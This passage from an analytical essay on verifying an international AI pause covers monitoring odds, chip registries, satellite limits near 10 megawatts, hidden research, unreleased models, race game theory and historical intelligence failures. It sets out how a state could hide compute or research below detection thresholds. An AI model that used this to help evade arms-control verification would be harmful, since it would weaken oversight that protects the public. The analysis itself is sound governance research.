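Analysts would learn more from a government's response to a concrete offer. Suppose its rival proposed a joint limit, with inspections good enough to catch cheating early. If a government that wanted a pause had a 40% chance of accepting, and one that wanted to win had only a 5% chance, acceptance would raise the analysts' estimate that the government wanted a pause from 50% to 89%. Refusal would lower it only to about 39%. Coe and Vaynman's work suggests that a government that wanted the pause might still refuse because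 it feared what the inspectors would learn.

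## How much AI progress could stay hidden?

A government may learn something about what a rival wants from its reply to a concrete offer, but after a deal the government also has to judge what the rival is doing. Its evidence will usually be that inspectors and intelligence services looked for a covert project and found none.

### What finding nothing proves

Suppose, with invented figures, that a government thinks there is a 20% chance its rival has a covert project, and that its monitoring would detect such a project 70% of the time and never produce a false alarm. In 1,000 such situations, 200 would involve a covert project, and the government would detect 140 of them and miss 60. It would also detect nothing in the 800 situations without a project. If it detected nothing, the chance that a covert project existed would therefore be 60 in 860, or about 7%.

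If monitoring finds nothing, the government can be 93% confident that its rival is holding back. That is well above the trust threshold of two thirds in the milder of the earlier examples, but so was the 80% confidence it had before it looked. 93% is still below the threshold of 22/23, or about 96%, for the example in which being left behind would be a disaster. For the government's confidence to reach that threshold, monitoring would have to find about 82% of covert projects.

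In general, let q be the initial probability of a covert project, d the chance of detecting one and p* the trust threshold. Finding nothing is reassuring enough if

d ≥ 1 − [(1 − q)/q] × [(1 − p*)/p*].

| Initial chance of a covert project | Detection needed for a threshold of 2/3 | Detection needed for a threshold of 22/23 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | 14% |
| 20% | None | 82% |
| 50% | 50% | 95% |
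| 80% | 88% | 99% |

A government that fears disaster needs only modest monitoring if it starts with a 5% suspicion, but very good monitoring if it starts with 20%.

A second search helps only if it could find what the first one missed. If two independent searches would each detect 70% of hidden projects and both find nothing, the probability that a hidden project exists falls from 20% to about 2%. But if satellites would notice seven in ten possible projects and could never notice the other three, a first year of pictures showing nothing lowers the probability to about 7%, and a second year leaves it there.

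Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that a rational violator takes the route where it is least likely to get caught, so the weakest part of a monitoring system roughly determines the strength of the whole. If inspectors would catch 95% of violations at declared data centres but only 40% of those elsewhere, the chance of detection, d, should be set at 40%. Finding nothing would then lower a 20% suspicion of cheating only to about 13%.

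A state could hide data centres, chips, the real use of chips it has declared, new research ideas, or finished models it never releases. Some of these leave far more evidence than others.

### Chips with known owners and unknown addresses

The chips are fairly easy to count. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Epoch traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming the owners, and the other 3.36 million belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace much of this remainder too. That would leave about a million chips unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster.

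Knowing who owns the chips doesn't reveal where they are. The facilities Epoch has located hold about 3 million chips, only 15% of the total. Epoch was looking for large sites it could confirm from public sources, so a government with spies and inspectors should find more. But ownership records are less useful when the owner's government is suspected of cheating. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they do not cover how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement.

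A hidden stock of chips that added little to American capacity could add a lot to China's. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably detect data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, which is enough to run computing capacity equal to roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Below that size, the smaller a data centre is, the more its outdoor equipment looks like that of an ordinary commercial building.

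The 10-megawatt figure comes from one study, in which the researcher Joshua Clymer built a program to recognise data centres. In its sample, the program found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all the smaller ones, though there were only four. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites, but the study did not test sites whose owners were trying to hide them. Koopmanschap and Barten think that hiding 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult, but that nobody could fully rule out hidden sites of between 10,000 and 100,000.

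There are also many more small sites to check. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. If a search wrongly flagged 1% of them, inspectors would have to visit 3 to 13 sites needlessly at the 10-megawatt threshold, or 100 to 300 at the 0.1-megawatt threshold. Even these counts include only known data centres.

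### Why the search for hidden sites fails first

Whether a 10-megawatt limit is good enough depends on how much compute a violation takes. Proposed agreements usually cap the number of arithmetic operations that developers may use to train a model. The caps that Koopmanschap and Barten compare range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the next table assumes that it achieves 40% of that speed in practice.

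| Limit on training | H100s needed to exceed it in a year | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | 80 | 0.08 megawatts |
| 10²⁵ operations | 800 | 0.8 megawatts |
| 10²⁷ operations | 80,000 | 80 megawatts |

To break the loosest limit within a year, a state would need a site far too large for satellites to miss, unless it spread the work over several sites. Breaking the strictest limit would take less than a hundredth of the power a site must draw for satellites to detect it reliably.

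Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), from MIRI's technical governance team, propose the strictest limit on training in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They set it low because nobody knows how much training would produce dangerous abilities. DeepSeek's R1 took about four times as many operations as this limit allows. To enforce it, they would ban anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. A higher limit is easier to verify but allows stronger models, and as methods improve, the same limit allows still stronger ones.

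That improvement also shrinks the site a cheater would need. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a model that needs 100,000 H100-equivalents today would need about 11,000 in two years and 3,700 in three. Power use would fall faster, because chips also do about 1.6 times as much work per watt each year. A project that needs 100 megawatts today would need about 21 after one year and 4 after two, dropping below the 10-megawatt line in about 18 months.

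These rates describe ordinary, mostly open development. An agreement to restrict research should lower them, while AI that automated research could raise them. In an open race, better methods would also help whoever had the most chips, so a small hidden cluster would stay behind. But during a pause, the state that complies stops advancing, so a small hidden project may eventually overtake it.

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that as the required compute falls, finding hidden capacity fails before monitoring known chips or tracking new ones as they leave the factory. A lower threshold increases the number of chips that need watching, but it does not make a known chip harder to watch. Production is also concentrated, with only three companies making the fast memory that AI chips need and one, ASML, making the most advanced machines for printing circuits. If tracking failed, governments could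 halt production. A secret chip factory might become feasible one day, but it would still be easier to spot than the data centre it supplied.

This ranking assumes that inspectors can control the chips they know about. As a fallback, Koopmanschap and Barten propose switching off any data centre whose work nobody can verify. That is technically reliable, but a government whose economy depended on the data centre might refuse. Declared chips could then conceal more AI progress than a hidden building could.

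Inspectors could try to account for all the work that declared chips do. An operator would declare what its chips had computed, and inspectors would repeat random pieces of that work on computers both sides trusted. They would also use sensors to measure the chips' power use and check whether the declared work explained it. Baker and colleagues warn that measurements from outside the chips are imprecise, so this approach suits an agreement that can tolerate a small share of undeclared work. If a country had a million declared chips and inspectors could account for 98% of their work, the remaining 2% would equal the output of 20,000 chips, twice as many as a site on the edge of satellite detection could hold.

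### What several kinds of monitoring could catch together

A state could probably hide many small clusters if it had the chips, so Scher and Thiergart propose tracking the chips themselves. Fewer than 20 factories make them, whereas the world has tens of thousands of data centres, most of which do no AI work. Countries would declare their chips in a registry, and inspectors would visit data centres to check a random sample of the chips. Cameras would then record any chips being removed.

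Inspectors could check a country's declared chips by looking for a random sample instead of every chip. If 1,000 of 100,000 declared chips had disappeared, inspectors who looked for 300 chosen at random would have a 95% chance of discovering that at least one was missing. But they would learn nothing about chips that the country had never declared. Millions of chips were already in use when Scher and Thiergart wrote, and no central registry had recorded where they went.

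Intelligence services and whistleblowers would have to help with detecting hidden AI work. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of monitoring, each of which could in principle check every part of an agreement. One uses security features inside the chips, and two use outside devices that record either the data passing between chips or physical signs such as power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence work. Satellite images and inspections of suspicious sites only supplement these layers, because a determined state could get round them.

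Combining layers quickly raises the chance of detection if they fail for different reasons. Suppose, with invented figures, that whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence each have a 40% chance of exposing a hidden site. Together they would expose it 78% of the time, and a fourth independent layer would raise this to 87%, enough for the stricter threshold in the first example. But the first three layers all depend on people. If the project employed only a few very loyal people, all three might fail together, and their combined chance would be much closer to 40%.

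A covert project is much more likely to be exposed if many people work on it. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors in the technical paper on OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 in the one on Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 in the one on Google's Gemini. If each of 300 people had an independent 0.5% chance of exposing a covert project, the chance of exposure would be 78%, compared with 14% for 30 people. Baker and colleagues expect automation to reduce the number of people a project needs, although some would still have to build and maintain the data centre.

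The layers that rely on people are also the closest to ready. Baker and colleagues think these layers could provide some assurance with little preparation, but are unsure how reliable it would be. They think a state could probably defeat the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. In early 2025, most of the technical problems they list were getting little or no attention. As examples of funding, they cite $4.1 million in grants in 2024 and a further $2–10 million that funders announced in 2025 for hardware security mechanisms.

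Scher and Thiergart reach a similar judgement. They think governments could set up a chip registry within a year and begin physical inspections almost immediately, but that chips that can reliably report their own location are two to four years away. Most of the other methods they review also need years of research. They still consider verification feasible at short notice, because inspectors with enough access could often make up for missing technology. Governments may refuse this access, since it could expose their secrets.

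Some of those development times have now passed, but Koopmanschap and Barten wrote in 2026 that nobody had finalised a way to control known chips or track new ones. None of these researchers gives an overall probability of detection, so the 70% in the first example could be too high or too low, and two governments might reasonably disagree about it.

### Research that needs no new building

A better training method can make the same chips much more productive without changing anything an inspector can count. Baker and colleagues chose to account for compute partly because algorithms take up little physical space. Scher and Thiergart say algorithmic progress comes mostly from ordinary research and engineering, which can happen in offices that look like any others.

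Suppose two states each have 100,000 declared chips and agree to stop both large training runs and research on better algorithms. One complies, but the other secretly continues its research and triples its algorithms' efficiency each year. After two years, its chips could do the work of 900,000 running the old algorithms. Inspectors would still count 100,000 chips on each side and might have seen no forbidden training. If the agreement then collapsed, the state that cheated would start with nine times the other's effective computing power.

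A secret programme would probably progress more slowly than the threefold estimate, which describes a whole field whose members learn from each other and test ideas on large numbers of chips. Limits on compute would prevent some of those tests, and Baker and colleagues mention rules on the most expensive experiments as one way to gain time. But a state could still learn from small experiments or develop ideas to test later.

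Scher and colleagues therefore combine limits on chips with a ban on research that moves towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Enforcing the ban would depend heavily on watching people. Scher and Thiergart estimate that only hundreds to thousands of experts could contribute to frontier AI or the most advanced chips, and think governments could begin tracking them within a year. An expert's disappearance would be a useful warning, but governments would find it much harder to notice an expert who stayed in the same job and worked on a forbidden idea.

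If monitoring would reveal only a fifth of secret research programmes, a government that saw a 20% chance that its rival had one would lower that estimate to 17% after finding nothing. The government could therefore be nearly certain that its rival had no large hidden data centre and remain almost as worried as before about secret research.

### Models that stay inside the laboratory

A developer can also finish a model and keep it for its own use. The model is a set of files that can run in an existing data centre, usually on less compute than it took to train. Its effects might eventually show up in the economy, science or weapons, but Baker and colleagues warn that this evidence could come too late, especially if the developer used the model only to speed up its own AI research.

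Public comparisons of Chinese and American AI leave these models out. They usually measure how far open-weight models, which anyone can download, lag behind closed models, which users can access only through the developer. The best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American, so the comparison roughly tracks the gap between the two countries.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) finds the date when a publicly available closed model first reached an open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap had been 64 days when Kimi's weights came out in November, and it grew because no better open-weight model appeared in the next 29 days. Epoch AI, using a different index of general ability, found an average gap of four months in early 2026.

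The gap looks larger in cybersecurity. Barry measured it for GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Britain's AI Security Institute tested two slightly older Chinese models and reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that they performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

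| Estimate | What it measures | Gap between released models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, December 2026 | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average from January 2026 | 4 months |
| Barry | Cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| AISI | Cybersecurity, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |

Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private models. The real American lead equals the lead in released models, plus the time American developers hold a model before releasing it, minus the time Chinese developers hold theirs. If the lead in released models is three months, and American developers wait four months while Chinese developers wait one, the real lead is six months. If the delays are reversed, there is no lead.

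A change in the published gap is therefore hard to interpret. If Chinese companies stopped releasing their best models, China would appear to fall behind even if its research was speeding up. American analysts could mistake a covert project for restraint, or a commercial decision to keep a model private for a covert project. Chinese analysts would have the same difficulty if an American company delayed a release.

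### Opening up the research

Plan A would address this problem by letting each side see the other's research. According to Planned Obsolescence, a blog by an employee of the AI evaluation organisation METR, this means that, roughly speaking, anyone could see whatever a company's own researchers can see, including training code and model designs, and could run the same experiments.

This would make secret progress inside a declared laboratory much harder. Outsiders would not have to guess in advance which facts might matter, and researchers from rival companies, who know best what to look for, could point out violations as they happened. The two governments could also write simpler rules, since they would not have to define every forbidden technique before they could look for it.

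METR's recent assessment of the risk that companies lose control of their AI shows how limited outsiders' access can be. METR had to explain how each question related to that risk, so it could not simply ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and for months only a small group at METR could see everything the companies had provided.

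*Planned Obsolescence* calls total research transparency "a very tall order". It would wipe out extremely valuable trade secrets, and the United States would give up much of its lead over China. It would make progress in declared laboratories easier to see but do little to expose undeclared ones. A covert project could use everyone else's discoveries while publishing nothing, so it would need fewer chips and a smaller building, which would make it harder to find.

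In a weaker version, companies would let in independent auditors but would not publish their own research. The blog calls this more likely and expresses hope that auditors working inside companies can achieve a lot. In METR's first exercise of this kind, one of its employees spent three weeks inside a company and could not discuss the findings even with their own manager. An international agreement would need many more auditors, and each government would have to trust their conclusions without seeing most of the evidence.

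## Does more or faster information calm a race?

An auditor inside a rival's laboratory could report how capable its best model is, or whether the laboratory has stopped training a stronger one. A government could use the first kind of information to judge how close the race is, and the second to learn whether it would be holding back alone. In formal models, either kind can calm a race, but either can also make disaster more likely.

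### Knowing how close the rival is

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes teams that can go faster by taking fewer precautions. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ (mu) and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds AI first. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, the result is a disaster for everyone. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e measures enmity. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

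Suppose two such enemies know each other's capability, and one leads by 0.4. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6, the follower would cut its own to just under 0.2 and win, because a 20% chance of success is better than certain defeat. The leader therefore has to cut its safety to 0.4, where the follower could overtake it only by making disaster certain. The leader then wins, with a 60% chance of disaster. In general, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1, so two teams that know they are equally capable take no precautions.

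A team that knows only its own capability can't react to a close rival. With two teams and e = 1, its safety level is half its capability, up to 1, so weak teams gamble and strong ones don't. A reckless team can then win only if both teams are weak, and when μ is large that is rarer than two teams being close. Teams that don't know even their own capability all choose the same safety level. The formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

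| Enmity and range of capability | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, μ = 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| e = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

A larger μ means skill matters more than cutting corners. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams share more about their capabilities when both μ and enmity are low, and keep them secret when either is higher. They add that secrecy can hinder the trust needed for an agreement. Their model has no such agreement, because the teams choose once and none can stop.

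### When a small lead is not decisive

In that model, the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck play a part. Two states again trade safety for speed, but a state whose score is higher by k now wins with probability

1/(1 + e^(−mk)),

where e is the usual mathematical constant and m is the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning if m is 1, 77% if m is 6 and 98% if m is 20.

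When capabilities are made public, states that discover they are far apart compete less, but states that discover they are close cut corners. In the main simulation, with μ = 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, public information is safer than private information when m is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above 6. If luck matters a lot, cutting corners does little to help a state beat a close rival, so even states that know they are level can be careful. States that know only their own capability change their behaviour much less as luck becomes more important. A race in which states know no one's capability, including their own, is never more dangerous than one in which each knows only its own.

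Openness can do little harm even in a decisive race. If the higher score always won, the chance of disaster in the simulated example would be about 49% whether capabilities were private or public. If skill mattered more, with μ at 3, the chance would be 13% with private capabilities and 27% with public ones.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate decisiveness with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942, the estimates had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast when it would have a bomb. It then spent far more to speed up the work and became less cautious.

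They use the space race as their example of close rivals with public capabilities. The American satellite programme had fallen behind schedule when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, and the United States launched its own satellite four months later. Their example of a state that wrongly thinks it is far behind is the United States during its missile build-up of the same period, when Soviet boasts encouraged it to arm faster. These cases show that the mechanisms are plausible, but they are weak tests because each was chosen to illustrate one combination of conditions. An early satellite also carried little risk of a disaster that would harm both countries.

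By their reasoning, a race is more decisive when the technology is a new version of something that already exists, as new AI models largely are. Published comparisons put the best American and Chinese models only a few months apart. If the race is both decisive and close, precise public information about who is ahead could be dangerous. But if China is many years behind in chips, as Bessent said, showing the size of the gap could calm both sides. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest identifying states that are far behind and offering them technology or payments to stay out of the race.

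People who are behind may respond less calmly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe development and a faster, better-paid option that built up a risk for the player who chose it. Participants chose the unsafe option more often when they were falling behind or after their opponent had chosen it, and less often when they were ahead. These patterns come from exploratory analyses and need further testing, but they suggest that a government might speed up if it learned it was behind, at least while it still hoped to catch up.

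### Seeing at once that the rival has stopped

In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study the effect of news that a rival has stopped. Their model has two firms, though they note that it may also apply to states such as the United States and China. Both firms advance at the same speed until they stop, and a firm that stops can never restart. It keeps earning from the technology it has, but its profits shrink while its rival continues. Until both firms have stopped, development also risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits forever.

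If each firm immediately sees the other stop, there is a limit to how far they race. At some point, the danger of another step outweighs the extra profit, even for a firm whose rival has stopped. Either firm can then stop, knowing that the other will see this and no longer want to continue alone, so neither goes past that point. In equilibrium, they either stop there together or both stop sooner, one after the other.

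Suppose two firms have perfect information, and each firm's own progress raises its profits by 10% a year, whatever its rival has built. The risk of disaster starts at 2% a year and grows by 20% a year. Both firms stop when the risk reaches 10% a year, after about eight years. By then there has been about a one-in-three chance of disaster, so perfect information ends the race without making it safe.

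### When the news arrives late

A detection lag is the time it takes one side to learn what the other has done. During the lag, a firm that stops first falls behind while the danger continues. That firm wants its rival to notice and stop too, whereas Gan's response window concerns catching a cheat in time.

Fudenberg and Koh work this out for a constant rate of disaster, λ. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, its rival's progress lowers them at rate β, and it discounts the future at rate r. News of a stop arrives at rate ω, so the average lag is 1/ω. They assume λ is greater than α, so both firms would stop immediately if news were instant.

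If both race forever, profits grow at α − β, while discounting and the risk of disaster reduce their value at r + λ. Per unit of current profit, racing is therefore worth

1/(r + λ − α + β).

A firm that stops first sees its profits shrink at rate β until its rival notices. The rival then stops as well, and a steady profit without any danger is worth 1/r. Averaged over the possible lags, stopping first is worth

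(r + ω)/[r(ω + r + λ + β)].

The two values are equal when (r + ω)(r + λ − α + β) = r(ω + r + λ + β). Multiplying this out and cancelling leaves ω(λ − α + β) = rα, so the threshold is

ω = rα/(λ − α + β).

With r = 0.1, λ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, this is 0.05/0.75, or 1/15. If time is measured in years, the average lag at the threshold is 15 years. These parameter values break the paper's condition that r be greater than α − β, but the payoffs are still finite because r + λ exceeds α − β.

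If news travels more slowly than this, racing forever is an equilibrium and leads to certain disaster, even though each firm would stop if it knew the other had. There are also equilibria in which both stop. If news travels faster, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium. Each would still rather stop second, so they may continue past the ceiling for a time. When news is fast enough, the expected overshoot is roughly proportional to the average lag.

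A 15-year lag seems very long for a technology that would cause a disaster within about a year on average. At the threshold, the rival would notice the stop before a disaster only about once in 16 times. Stopping first still pays as well as racing because the possible gain is so large. A safe joint stop is worth 10 years of current profit, and racing is worth less than 1.2. Other values change how quickly the news has to arrive:

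| Change to the example | Longest average lag at which stopping first pays |
|---|---|
| No change | 15 years |
| Disaster rate λ falls from 1 to 0.6 | 7 years |
| Discount rate r rises from 0.1 to 0.2 | 7.5 years |
| Gain from own progress α rises from 0.5 to 0.8 | 5.6 years |
| Loss from rival's progress β rises from 0.25 to 0.5 | 20 years |

The last row holds even though a firm loses more by stopping alone when β is higher. The firm bears that loss for as long as its rival races, so a higher β hurts endless racing even more.

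### When the rival may never stop

So far, each firm has been sure that if it stopped, its rival would stop too on learning of it. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm thinks its rival may be a type that never stops. They measure trust as the odds that the rival is willing to stop, so odds of 0.09 mean a probability of 0.09/1.09, or about 8.3%.

Two willing firms could agree to stop on the same date. If both do, each gets 10, which is C in the notation used earlier. R, the payoff from an endless race, is 1.18, and S, the payoff from stopping beside a rival that never does, is 0.74. The remaining payoff, T, comes from racing past the agreed date and stopping only on proof that the rival has stopped:

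T = (r + ω)/[r(ω + r + λ − α)].

The trust threshold is again (R − S)/[(C − T) + (R − S)]. Faster news doesn't change C, R or S, but it raises T, because a firm that waits for proof gets it sooner and spends less time in danger. Cutting the average lag from 3.3 years to one year raises T from 4.4 to 6.9 and the threshold from 7.3% to 12.2%.

If a joint stop fails, one firm can still stop alone and hope that a willing rival will follow when it finds out. Faster news makes this more attractive. The next table gives a firm's average payoff from each choice when trust is 8.3%.

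| Choice | Detection rate 0.3 (lag 3.3 years) | Detection rate 1 (lag 1 year) | Detection rate 2.5 (lag 5 months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop on the agreed date, as a willing rival does | 1.51 | 1.51 | 1.51 |
| Wait for proof while a willing rival stops on the date | 1.45 | 1.65 | 1.77 |
| Stop first while a willing rival waits for proof | 0.88 | 1.07 | 1.24 |
| Race forever | 1.18 | 1.18 | 1.18 |

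When news is slow, a firm does better by stopping on the agreed date than by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped. At a one-year lag, waiting is better, but if both firms wait, neither gets that proof. Stopping first is still worse than racing, so both race forever. At a five-month lag, stopping first is slightly better than racing, and a willing rival will follow.

The changes occur at detection rates of about 0.43 and 1.79. At these odds, cutting the average lag from more than 2.3 years to one year eliminates the chance of a joint stop. The firms regain a reason to stop only when the lag falls below about seven months, so a modest improvement in monitoring could do harm that only a larger one would undo.

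For a given lag, Fudenberg and Koh divide trust into three regions. When the lag is 3.3 years, they are:

| Trust | Probability that the rival is willing to stop | What can happen |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Below 7% | Both firms race forever in every equilibrium |
| Medium | 7% to 26% | Willing firms may stop at once or race forever |
| High | Above 26% | Endless racing between willing firms becomes less likely as trust grows |

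In the high region, the chance that two willing firms race forever is at most the square of the threshold odds divided by the actual odds. At 50% trust, this limit is about 12%. If trust is below about 4.7%, they race forever however quickly news travels.

These percentages are low because the firms in the example gain a lot from a joint stop and lose little by stopping alone. In the models of Baliga and Sjöström, by contrast, even a tiny doubt can cause a race. A government that expected to be ruined by stopping alone would need far more trust than these firms do.

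Low trust also limits the benefit of better news. If each firm really has an 8.3% chance of being willing to stop, both are willing less than 1% of the time. A disaster is then almost certain in any of the regions, because one firm that never stops is enough to cause it. The speed of news matters most when both sides are willing to stop but badly underestimate each other. Evidence of willingness could then help more than faster detection. With a one-year lag, raising trust from 8.3% to just over 11% would make stopping first worthwhile, even without better monitoring.

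### Pauses that can end and danger that remains

These results depend heavily on the assumption that a firm can never restart. Under that assumption, news that a rival has stopped proves it will never race again. No inspector could prove that about a government's pause. A government that could restart would also lose less by stopping first, because it could resume work if its rival didn't follow. A rival that waited for proof would therefore risk driving it back into the race. But each side would have to keep watching the other after both had stopped, a problem Fudenberg and Koh leave to later work.

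They also assume that the danger ends when development does. An appendix considers the case where danger continues at the level the most advanced firm has reached, so a firm weighs only the extra danger created by its next step. In the example with a constant rate of disaster, stopping would not improve safety, so neither firm would stop, however good its information. A real AI system might remain dangerous after a pause, since its owner could still use it, lose control of it or fail to prevent its theft.

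Their next paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), drops both assumptions. Firms can slow down, pause and resume. Safety research advances steadily, and disaster is possible whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, even during a pause. "Pacing" means that firms level with each other advance no faster than safety research. If the danger is low, the firms race. If it is high, pacing is an equilibrium and racing isn't. In between, both are possible. Suppose joint progress raises both firms' profits at 10% a year and safety research moves at half the firms' top speed. Both firms then do better by pacing than by racing if the effective rate of disaster from racing is above 5% a year.

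Hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain. If rivals can see a firm's capabilities only after it deploys them, a firm that breaks the arrangement can build a larger lead before they respond. This version of the model assumes that an undeployed system creates no danger, which is doubtful for AI that a company uses in its own research. Without that assumption, rivals would have another reason to want to know about each other's undeployed systems.

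### Which facts to share

If both governments already have an arrangement to pace development, each might therefore want to know the capability of the other's best internal model, so that it could respond early to a breach. In Armstrong and colleagues' one-off race, the same knowledge could lead them to abandon precautions, because neither can respond with restraint. This suggests agreeing on limits and responses before exchanging detailed measurements, at least when the two sides are close in capability.

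Warnings about danger can also reveal progress. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software, and the company began helping defenders fix them. Competitors also learned that Anthropic could build such a model. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that can prove it has found a danger without directly revealing how advanced it is. A rival may still infer that the laboratory is ahead, and speed up. In the model, advanced laboratories lose the most from this, so they keep quiet more often.

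Rewarding disclosure can then produce more warnings and a faster race. In an example with invented figures, 60% of the laboratories that find a danger are advanced, and the rival wants to speed up if it thinks there is at least a 40% chance that a warning came from an advanced laboratory. If the rival speeds up, the harm to the sender is 2 if it is advanced and 1 if it is not. On the same scale, the effort of preparing a warning is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 5. If the benefit of giving a warning rises from 1.4 to 2.1, laboratories report 18% of dangers instead of 12%, but the chance that a warning makes the rival speed up rises from 50% to 75%. In both cases, a warning leads the rival to estimate a 40% chance that the sender is advanced, so nothing in the warnings would show that the race had become faster.

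In Ding's analysis, if a laboratory gains nothing from a warning except a lower risk of a shared accident, its voluntary warnings still reduce that risk on balance, even when the rival speeds up. A confidential channel to defenders can also make each public warning less likely to provoke the rival. The incident channel between Washington and Beijing would not have this advantage, because the other government is the rival. Officials could still describe only the danger and the protective step it requires, leaving out test scores and methods.

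In Fudenberg and Koh's first model, a government that stops development has a reason to make this visible as soon as possible, so that a willing rival can follow. The compliance statements that Aarne and Petrie want chips to issue could help, but they would still reveal something about each side's progress. If both sides were known to be working right up to the same limit, each would learn that the other was close behind and would have more reason to cut corners if the agreement collapsed.

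## How often past suspicions of secret arming were right

No government has yet had to judge whether a rival was secretly breaking an AI pause, but governments have made similar judgements about atomic bombs, missiles and biological weapons. Historians can now compare those judgements with what existed. American officials greatly overestimated Germany's bomb project and the Soviet force of long-range missiles. They were right to suspect a secret Soviet biological weapons programme, but it was about ten times larger than they thought.

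### The German atomic bomb

German scientists discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in 1938, and their government began a uranium programme in April 1939, as Quinn (2014) recounts in *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*. American scientists had good reason to worry but very little information. In June 1942 the physicist Arthur Compton warned that Germany might drop atomic bombs on the United States in 1943, a year before the American ones would be ready. Wellerstein (2015), in *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?*, points out that Compton had seen no intelligence on the German project. He assumed that the Germans knew what the Americans knew. The warning also supported his effort to speed up the American programme.

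The Germans knew much the same science, but in 1942, just as the United States moved from research to building a bomb, they decided that the effort was too big and unlikely to succeed during the war. They kept only a modest programme of reactor research.

By the end of 1943, British intelligence had largely worked out that Germany was not making a serious effort to build an atomic bomb. It had a spy in German scientific publishing, could easily follow the movements of the physicist Werner Heisenberg, and saw no sign of the industrial effort a bomb would need. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project, replied in January 1944 that the evidence was "indirect and negative" and that he couldn't treat the question as closed while definite possibilities remained.

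The Allies got proof only when their troops reached the laboratories. In November 1944, the Alsos mission, a team of scientists and soldiers that followed the front line, found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany had no bomb and was far behind even on reactors. Groves apparently had some doubts until the team captured the remaining German scientists and materials in the spring of 1945.

The discovery changed very little. Fear of a German bomb had started the American project, but the project had acquired another purpose by the time that fear proved unfounded. Work continued until the first American test eight months later, and in August 1945 the United States used the bomb on Japan, which had none. Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to leave the Los Alamos laboratory after the German threat faded. Emery-Xu and colleagues recall that Einstein, who had helped alert President Roosevelt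 to the danger, later said he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that Germany would fail.

### The missile gap

The "missile gap" of the late 1950s grew out of a mistake about bombers. At a Soviet air show in 1955, American attachés counted 28 long-range bombers, and Air Force analysts assumed that about twice as many existed. The official forecast soon rose to 500 bombers within four or five years. Economists at the CIA then studied tail numbers in photographs and concluded that the Moscow factory was making the planes in batches of five, not ten. In 1957, the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile and launched Sputnik. According to a chapter by the journalist Fred Kaplan, reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, analysts then dropped the bomber forecast but applied the figure of 500 to missiles, because they still believed that Moscow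 wanted a force of that size.

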